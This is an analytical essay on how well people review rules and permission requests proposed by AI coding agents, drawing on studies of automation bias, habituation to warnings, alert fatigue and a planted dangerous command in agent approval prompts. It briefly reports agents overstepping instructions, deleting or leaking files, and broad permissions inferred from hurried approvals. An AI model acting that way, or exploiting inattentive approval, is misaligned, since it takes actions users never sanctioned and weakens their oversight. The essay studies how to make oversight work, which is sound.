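### What a yes is worth

Suppose an agent proposes 100 rules, of which 80 are right, and the reviewer performs like the average participant in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The reviewer accepts 73.9% of the 80 right rules, or about 59, and 51% of the 20 wrong ones, or about 10. Of the 69 rules that take effect, 85% are right, compared with 80% of those proposed.

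The table repeats the calculation for a set in which half the rules are right and for one in which 30% are. The 30% figure is the share of Daikon's invariants that Hellendoorn and colleagues found to be right on real projects.

| Right before review | Right rules accepted | Wrong rules accepted | Right rules rejected | Wrong rules rejected | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 85% |
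| 50% | 37 | 26 | 13 | 24 | 59% |
| 30% | 22 | 36 | 8 | 34 | 38% |

In each case, approval multiplies the odds that a rule is right by about 1.45 (73.9 divided by 51). For example, it raises odds of 4 to 1 (80%) to 5.8 to 1 (85%). So if an agent's proposals are poor, most of the rules that pass this review may still be wrong.

The results from Staats and colleagues vary more. If a set is 80% right before review, their average rates for each class and university imply that it would be between 84% and 92% right afterward. Only three to seven students judged each class in each session, so the best and worst results may be partly due to chance.

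Review halves the number of wrong rules in force, from 20 to 10, so it is more useful than the rise from 80% to 85% makes it look. But it also discards 21 sound rules, about two thirds of all rejections. Review is worthwhile only if a wrong rule does more than twice as much harm as losing a sound one.

A permitting rule easily meets that condition. Without a sound permission, the agent has to keep asking, but if D is accepted, the company could lose its customer database. Whether a restricting rule meets the condition depends on the case. Without A, the agent could introduce a bug that refunds too much, whereas B would do no harm until order numbers reached nine digits.

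### Adding a second reviewer

One possible remedy is to require two approvals. If both reviewers perform at the rates above and their mistakes are independent, they both accept 54.6% of the sound rules (73.9% of 73.9%) and 26% of the wrong ones. From the set with 80 sound rules, both reviewers would accept about 44 sound rules and 5 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted rules would be right. However, requiring both approvals would exclude 36 sound rules, compared with 21 under a single reviewer.

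Assuming that reviewers miss errors independently overstates how much a second reviewer helps, because some errors are hard for almost everyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer catches 88% of ten obvious errors but only 10% of ten subtle ones, like the error in "common", which still averages 49%. Two reviewers together would miss almost none of the obvious errors but about eight of the ten subtle ones.

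Sound rules also vary in how convincing they look. For one function in Kaufman and Murali's study, only 18% of participants recognised the correct assertion. Suppose also that each reviewer accepts 92% of 60 sound rules that look plain and 20% of 20 sound rules that look odd, an average of 74%. The pair then accepts about 52 sound rules and 8 wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted rules are sound. In this invented example, the second reviewer raises that share by about one percentage point instead of four.

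Actual pairs of reviewers probably fall between 86% and 89%. Staats and colleagues found that most invariants were neither easy for everyone nor hard for everyone, and Jahangirova and colleagues found that participants agreed little more than they would by chance. Both findings suggest that reviewers' mistakes overlap only partly. With Proposal C, however, two developers who don't know the company's tax policy would have exactly the same blind spot.

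### Would the owner of the code do better?

These experiments used short functions and small classes, and the participants were judging strangers' code with little at stake. Kaufman and Murali gave each participant a $12 gift card, and nobody would have to live with a rule they had wrongly approved. Siu and colleagues paid for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best score, and accuracy was still low. But a small payment gives people much less reason to be careful than being responsible for a billing system does.

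A developer who maintains the billing code knows things the participants didn't. That developer might remember how the company assigns order numbers and reject B at once. The finding that experience made no difference is weak evidence against this advantage, because it concerns years of programming in general rather than years with one system.

Some evidence also suggests that expertise helps. In the experiment by Jahangirova and colleagues, professionals answered correctly 48% of the time and students 25%, though only six professionals took part. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people familiar with formal logic did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

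The best result comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on turning written descriptions of programs into formal specifications. One of its authors checked 300 specifications against their descriptions, part by part, and found 21 of the 22 errors that the project confirmed. A mathematical proof revealed the other. The true catch rate may be lower, because the count excludes errors that both methods missed. The reviewer also had a set of questions for each part and had to produce a failing test for every error, which is far more than most people do before approving something.

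But owners may share the assumptions behind a mistake. The programmer who put the discount and tax steps in the wrong order would probably find C natural. The "null" example suggests the same danger, since the invariant looked right to people who expected the stack to behave as its designer intended. Careful specialists also miss errors. Lahiri describes an evaluation in which automatic checks found five faulty specifications that human labelling had missed.

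Real systems also make the task harder in ways that familiarity may not offset. In the experiments, the documentation stated what each function was for, and participants could assume that the code was correct. Staats and colleagues left out invariants about what a function should receive, because a tester could not know what the author intended. A reviewer of business rules often has to work out that intent.

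Better models may shift the errors in the same direction. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, on faulty programs. Some of the specifications these models wrote wrongly accepted the faulty code, more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. If that holds for agents, reviewers will see fewer careless proposals like B and a larger share like C.

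An owner would therefore probably catch well over half of the proposals that resemble B, though not necessarily of those that resemble C. If an owner rejected 75% of wrong rules and 10% of sound ones, and 80% of the proposed rules were sound, 94% of the approved rules would be sound. No experiment has yet shown that owners reach those rates.

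## Why people accept what a machine suggests

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted about half of the wrong assertions, although no agent had requested their approval. In ratification, an agent has already judged the rule sound and requests approval. Research on automation bias suggests that people check less in that situation. Most of this research comes from aviation and medicine and concerns single instrument readings, diagnoses or figures, and none of it tested proposed rules.

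### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, Skitka measured two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

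On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid still improved their overall performance. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the aid responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for students without it. Across all 100 events, students with the aid got about 89 right and those without it got about 84. An agent that proposes rules could be worth having for the same reason. A developer who would never have thought of Proposal A, the limit on refunds, gains a useful rule, even if they also approve Proposal B.

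In the billing example, approving B, C or D would be an error of commission. The error of omission would be failing to notice that the agent never proposed a limit on the total refunded per order. This is harder to avoid than the omissions in the simulator, where a student could discover an unannounced event by looking at the gauge. The reviewer sees four proposals, and nothing on the screen indicates that a fifth is missing.

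A list of proposals can also make it seem that the agent has covered everything. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias in medicine is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, which gives the clinician a reason to stop looking. A reviewer who has dealt carefully with four proposals may likewise feel that the refund rules are complete.

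### Do people fail to look, or look and disregard?

The students who followed wrong instructions may never have checked the gauges, or they may have checked them and believed the aid anyway. To find out which, Skitka removed the need to check. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to decide which engine to shut down. They made this choice 18 times, with varying levels of risk and stated reliability for the computer and the gauges.

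Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the group had no general preference for the computer. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, though some individuals leaned one way or the other. A similar experiment about a car with a warning computer averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they hadn't checked the other instruments.

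If that is right, showing the reviewer the contrary evidence should help a great deal. A reviewer who sees Proposal C beside a tax policy that requires the opposite would probably notice the conflict. But Skitka's students had an easier task than most reviewers, because they knew from the scenario that the two sources disagreed and how reliable each one was. A developer isn't told how often the code reflects company policy.

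Having the evidence in view isn't always enough, either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who followed wrong advice after opening information that was sufficient to show the mistake, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports on professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who says "I checked it against the policy" may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

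In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that attention explains much of the problem. They distinguish automation bias from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the automated one gets too little. Automation bias depends partly on the same process, because someone who takes the machine's advice as settled has less reason to attend to other evidence.

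They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

Training had slightly better results in Skitka's second simulator experiment, which involved 144 students working alone or in pairs. Students given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Telling students that they must verify every directive didn't reliably reduce that number, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, about a third fewer than those given the usual instructions. But the lesson had no effect on errors of omission, perhaps because knowing that an aid can miss things doesn't tell students where to look.

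### From watching instruments to reading a rule

The simulator results apply only partly to the review of proposed rules. The students had about ten seconds to react to a gauge while also doing a joystick task that required constant attention. A reviewer can spend an hour on one rule without having to do anything else at the same time. The 41% rate for unannounced events is therefore a poor estimate of how often reviewers overlook a missing rule, though reviewers could well share the students' habit of waiting for the machine to flag a problem.

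The rate for wrong instructions transfers somewhat better because each instruction called for a separate decision about one statement, and evidence against it was available. Time pressure probably raised the rate, so 65% is more useful as a warning that people accept wrong suggestions than as a forecast of how often they will.

How much of the attention problem remains depends on when the agent asks. A developer who receives Proposal D halfway through fixing a bug has competing tasks, much like the students, while someone who has set aside an afternoon to review rules does not. Separately, repeated requests can wear down attention even without a competing task.

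The experiment with pairs is also weaker evidence about ratification than it might seem. A second person on board didn't reduce either kind of error, but the second student was also working through up to 75 multiplication problems, and only the first could press the buttons. That is quite different from asking two developers to judge a rule separately and requiring both to approve it.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

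Medical experiments are closer to ratification, because a clinician usually judges one case at a time and can think before answering. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation Bias* (2012), concentrating on health care. In the results that were comparable enough to pool, wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. If clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

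Some later experiments found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
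|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, whereas Goddard and colleagues compared bad advice with none. Some of the drop therefore comes from losing a correct hint, so the wrong suggestions must have done less harm than the table implies.

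The same caution applies to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran from June to August 2025. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

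Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained an error, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the altered cases was about 28 points.

The physicians could ignore the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger than the average effect. The trial also shows that a course on AI doesn't make people immune to flawed recommendations, but without an untrained group, it can't show whether the course helped.

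Neither experiment had anyone work without suggestions, so they leave open whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice helped considerably, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what the participants achieved unaided.

These findings should apply to reviewing rules better than the simulator's do, because the professionals knew their subject, had time to think and answered one question at a time. But a radiologist can form an opinion from the mammogram itself, whereas a developer looking at the billing code can find only evidence in favour of Proposal C. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check. If so, reviewers will defer most on rules that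 depend on what the company intended.

### When the question is "Is this correct?"

When an agent proposes a rule, it usually shows the rule to a person and asks for confirmation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of question with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table appeared below a figure attributed to an AI and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them control the errors.

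The first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. Of the other seven, four were wrong and three were correct. Participants judged about two thirds of these seven correctly.

They caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, even though the rules appeared in the tutorial and on every screen.

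A similar pattern seems likely for proposed rules. If the agent proposes a refund limit of $500 and the limit in the on-screen policy is $50, most reviewers will probably notice the difference. Proposal C is more like the third kind of error, because comparing it with the code reveals no mismatch.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer wrong suggestions (a lower catch rate) but also fewer correct ones (a lower false rejection rate), so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

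That trade-off may be acceptable for emissions figures, but it is a bad one for permissions. If developers have to write a safer rule before they can reject Proposal D, some will approve it to avoid the work. The company then avoids needlessly rejecting a few sound permissions, but risks giving the agent a way to delete the company's database.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. About 1,200 participants had also answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, so something else about these participants may explain it. Even so, a team might not want to leave ratification solely to the person who most wanted to install the agent.

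The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it shows who misses errors and which kinds they miss, but not how many they miss because of the suggestions.

Another reason people say yes is what survey researchers call acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, most of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while most of another, randomly chosen group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. At least some people must have been ready to agree with either statement.

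People answer differently when a question offers alternatives. In a comparison by the Pew Research Center, 55% of people agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When the question also offered diplomacy, only 33% chose military strength. Part of the difference may come from people who hadn't thought of diplomacy until the question mentioned it. Similarly, a reviewer who is asked "The system applies discounts after tax. Confirm?" could fail to consider that discounts should come off first.

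Acquiescence should matter most when the reviewer has no firm view, as when a developer has never considered whether discounts apply before or after tax. However, survey respondents have little at stake, and most of this research concerns opinions, which have no correct answer. The research supports expecting a bias towards yes when people ratify constraints, but it doesn't show how large that bias would be.

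Beck and colleagues base their theory on a survey procedure in which one person checks the code that another has assigned to an answer. The checker tends to save effort and to assume that the existing code follows some logic. A reviewer who assumes the same of an agent's proposal could miss its mistakes. Proposal B has an obvious logic, and a reviewer may stop checking once they see it.

### Testing a rule only on cases that fit

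Even a reviewer who does check may choose cases that can't reveal the error. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted, and they were to announce the rule once they felt sure of it.

A typical student guessed that the numbers go up by two and tried 8, 10, 12, then perhaps 1, 3, 5. Wason said that each set fit his rule, and the student grew more confident. But the rule was only that the numbers increase. Trying 1, 2, 50 would have shown that the guess was too narrow, because those numbers fit the real rule but don't go up by two. Only six of the 29 students found the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

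Proposal B can mislead a reviewer in the same way. A reviewer will naturally count the digits in some existing orders, but only a number that breaks the proposed rule could reveal the mistake. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud sessions, people rarely looked for counterexamples unless they already had doubts.

Testing cases that fit a rule sometimes works, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. It fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the real rule, so every case that fits the guess also fits the real rule. When a proposed rule is too broad, a case that fits it can reveal the problem. A Python command that deletes the customer database would show that Proposal D is too broad, but the first examples to come to mind will be the test scripts that developers have been approving all along.

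Wason's participants had to invent the rule themselves, while a reviewer judges one that the agent has proposed. Reviewers could be more critical of the rule because it is somebody else's idea. They could also be less critical, because the agent may support its proposal with the examples it learned from, which will all fit the rule.

### People also reject good advice

People often reject correct suggestions from machines, which they would rarely do if they simply deferred to them. In one of Beck and colleagues' tables, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure. The programmers who judged assertions also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

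Researchers call the tendency to distrust automated advice "algorithm aversion." Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies of it had found the effect, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans overall.

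A trial of diagnosis may show that physicians do worse when they ignore a language model's good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it.

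The physicians who had the model didn't get its full benefit. They may have rejected good answers or asked questions that didn't elicit them. A reviewer doesn't face the second problem, because the agent's proposal is already on the screen.

People can also defer to a machine they distrust. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Asking reviewers whether they trust the agent is therefore a weak test of whether they check its proposals.

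The balance between the two tendencies depends partly on how reliable people think the machine is. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports that people question an automated system less once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time, and that people who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. An agent whose proposals are sound 50% to 80% of the time could fall on either side of that threshold. Early experience may matter less than expected. In Beck and colleagues' study, three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on how participants judged the next seven.

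Reviewers may therefore scrutinize better proposals less, but the company can still end up with fewer wrong rules. If an agent improves from 80 sound rules in 100 to 95, and its reviewers relax so much that they catch 25% of the wrong ones instead of 50%, the number of wrong rules in force falls from ten to about four.

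## What repeated requests do to attention

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session. A developer who uses an agent every day faces many more questions, and Anthropic says its permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The evidence on how this affects attention comes from studies of phone and browser warnings, clinical software, visual search and requests to approve single agent actions. None of these studies tested rules proposed by agents.

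### One dangerous command among routine ones

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. To test whether people would stop a command they should refuse, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

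Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate language model checks commands before they run. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands the check missed. Adding the testers as a second safeguard after the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

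Repetition can explain only part of the testers' result, because more than 80% of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little what happened to a test machine. Repetition also may not account for all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

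Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it published when it made auto mode the default. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic warned that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The people in the experiment were hired testers responding to a command in somebody else's project. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably do better, though it isn't clear by how much.

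### Could approving everything be sensible?

Approving prompts without reading them may be reasonable when nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, so reading all 1,000 takes about five and a half hours. If the dangerous command would take an hour to undo, the developer saves time by approving every prompt without reading it, but reading is worthwhile if the command would delete the customer database. The 97% approval rate could therefore reflect a sensible decision not to read, rather than careful reading or inattention.

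The planted command shows that the testers, at least, weren't reading carefully. If they had been approving commands because they had read them and found them harmless, most of them would have stopped at the one harmful command. But the result doesn't show that skipping the prompts was unreasonable, since they lost nothing by approving.

Such an approval is only weak evidence that a command is safe. If people refuse 3% of harmless commands, roughly the refusal rate among real users, and 13.6% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by about 11%. If they refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, the catch rate found after 50 prompts, an approval lowers the odds by about 2%, which is close to rubber-stamping. These figures are rough because the refusal rates for harmless and dangerous commands come from different groups. A developer can have good reasons for clicking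 through, but the company would still be wrong to count the click as a safety check.

Data from real use suggest that clicking through approval requests lets harmful actions past. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work, so the approval method may not account for the whole gap.

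### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

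In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is sensible, but they first have to notice that a request is unusual. When Anthropic's testers received a request that was both dangerous and out of place, 86% approved it. The two groups differ, and the survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report. Its volunteers may also care more about permissions than most people do.

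Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating a long series of approvals as a settled preference, since tiredness or a deadline can also produce one. An agent that infers Proposal D, the permission to run any Python command, from hurried approvals turns them into a policy.

### Messages that look alike

One cause of this decline is habituation, a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times. Unlike a tired person, a habituated person can still respond fully to something new.

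Brain imaging shows that repeated warnings quickly draw weaker responses across several areas of the brain. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, scanned 22 people while they looked at security warnings and ordinary program windows, six times each. Over the six viewings, activity fell steadily in visual and attention-related areas and rose in regions associated with mind-wandering. Some areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary windows, but the response to both faded at a similar rate. Participants only had to say whether each image was familiar from their own experience, so the study is evidence that attention fades, but it did not test whether decisions get worse.

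Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured decisions over a longer period. Each weekday for three weeks, students used their own Android phones to choose and install three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on these rules.

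The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. At the start they refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused only 55%. Students whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or animation refused 76%.

Refusals may have declined partly because the students learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. But both groups had the same chance to learn that, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that the warnings' unchanging appearance caused some of the decline. Refusals also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings, though not enough to stop the decline.

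Habituation can also spread to a message a person has never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". A single security warning replaced the score box after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

When the warning was a permission request that closely resembled the score box, about 25% of people who had sorted one picture clicked through it, compared with about 46% of those who had sorted fifteen. The rise was smaller for a request to install a browser extension, which looked fairly similar to the score box, and there was no significant change for two messages with a different design. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead, and those who had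 sorted fifteen pictures dismissed it no faster than those who had sorted one. People may also have learned where to click, and the experiment couldn't fully separate this from habituation.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), found the same carry-over in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. Making warnings look different from routine notices reduced it, as did requiring a different way of responding. According to the paper, it can occur even in people who consciously know that a warning isn't a routine notice.

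People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. These warnings appear when the browser suspects a particular danger, whereas an agent's prompts appear during ordinary work. The comparison suggests that people can still pay attention to requests for a decision if those requests usually signal a real danger.

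### Alerts in clinical software

Hospitals and clinics have a longer record of the same problem. Their software reminds clinicians about tests and vaccinations and warns them about drug interactions, but clinicians dismiss most of these messages. People often blame this on "alert fatigue". Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated what the term covers in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York, which included nearly 1.3 million reminders and more than 300,000 drug alerts.

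Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted them less often, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These percentages are relative differences between clinicians, so something else about those with many reminders, such as sicker patients, may explain part of the differences.

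If clinicians responded less to a message the more they saw it, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found this pattern only in one about flu vaccination, where the end of the flu season better explains the decline. This result and the phone experiment's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one may have looked like all the others from its first day. The carry-over that Vance and colleagues found would then have lowered acceptance before anyone began measuring it.

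A low acceptance rate in these records doesn't prove that clinicians missed anything, because many dismissals are correct. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond less often when responding is less often worthwhile. This is close to the argument that approving everything can be sensible.

Overloaded clinicians dismissed suggestions while developers approve commands, but both groups tended to give the answer that let them get on with their work. A tired reviewer of proposed rules might therefore approve everything if the agent waits for a yes, but reject everything if closing the window is quicker. Rejecting everything would keep A out of force along with B, C and D.

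### Errors that seldom occur

Even a reviewer who is still looking misses more errors when errors are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was present in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%.

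The effect extends beyond untrained volunteers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport security officers among those affected. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of real cancer screenings and baggage checks.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. The older explanation is that people come to expect nothing and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that they disengage from the task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a simpler possibility for some tasks, that people fall into a rhythm of answering "no" and respond too quickly. The cause matters for ratification because a reviewer who demands stronger evidence before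 objecting will at least reject fewer sound rules, whereas a reviewer whose mind has wandered misses errors without that benefit.

For proposed rules in general, the effect should be weak at present, because errors are common if 20 to 50 of every 100 rules are wrong. But a particular kind of error can still be rare. A reviewer might find a dozen rules like Proposal B, which only happens to fit the existing order numbers, for each one like D. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried adding common targets to a search to help people find the rare ones, without success. Of their seven remedies, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. Practice at rejecting rules like B may therefore do little to prepare a reviewer for rules like D.

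But visual search is only loosely similar to reading rules. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a weapon in a suitcase, whereas D is dangerous because of commands that don't appear on the screen.

### When reading the prompt would not help

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision, so even an attentive user could still approve a harmful action. A few reports involved both problems.

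An approval prompt usually shows the command but not how it will change the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which a reviewer can't learn from the command no matter how many times they read it.

These numbers can't show how often prompts mislead people, because nobody files a report when a vague prompt turns out to be harmless. They do show that uninformative prompts are a separate cause, which rest and fewer interruptions won't remove. The two causes also reinforce each other, since people who learn nothing from one prompt have little reason to read the next. Proposal C is also uninformative, because even an attentive reviewer can't tell from its wording what the company intended.

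### Do proposed rules escape the effect?

An agent would propose rules far less often than it asks to run commands. A rule also resembles a plan more than a command, because each one has different content that the reviewer has to read. In Anthropic's data, people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people who approve commands without much attention don't treat every request that way, though a rejected plan didn't necessarily contain an error.

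Making requests rare only partly protects attention. The students in the phone experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day, and their refusals still fell by a third or more when the warnings' design never changed. The permissions listed in the warnings changed from app to app, much as the content of proposed rules would change inside a fixed template. A few proposals a month would give attention more time to recover, but these studies didn't test such long gaps.

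A proposal's appearance may matter more than its frequency. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that asks the user to approve one long command. One option is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i" ("sed -i" edits files in place). Choosing it creates a standing rule, but the option appears in the same box and uses the same keys as hundreds of ordinary approvals. The Batman experiment suggests that users would carry over habits from those approvals to the rule, even the first time it appeared.

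Reviewers should therefore avoid most of the habituation when a rule appears rarely and on its own screen, but probably not when it is attached to a command prompt. Even a fresh reviewer can make mistakes, though. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment judged only ten assertions each and still missed half of the wrong ones.

### Fifty proposals in one batch

An agent that has just studied a codebase may propose all the rules it inferred at once. In a batch of fifty, a reviewer should expect 10 to 25 to be wrong. The programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent about two minutes on it. Reviewing fifty rules at that pace would take 100 minutes. At the half minute per invariant that Staats and colleagues gave their students, it would take 25 minutes, but those students accepted between a quarter and more than half of the incorrect invariants.

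The clinical records suggest that the number of requests that arrive together matters more than the total amount of work. However, the 30% reduction in acceptance per additional reminder can't be extrapolated to fifty reminders. Clinicians received about three per visit, and applying the same reduction 49 times would predict that people accept almost none. The records also don't show how often the clinicians who agreed with a reminder, or rejected it, were right.

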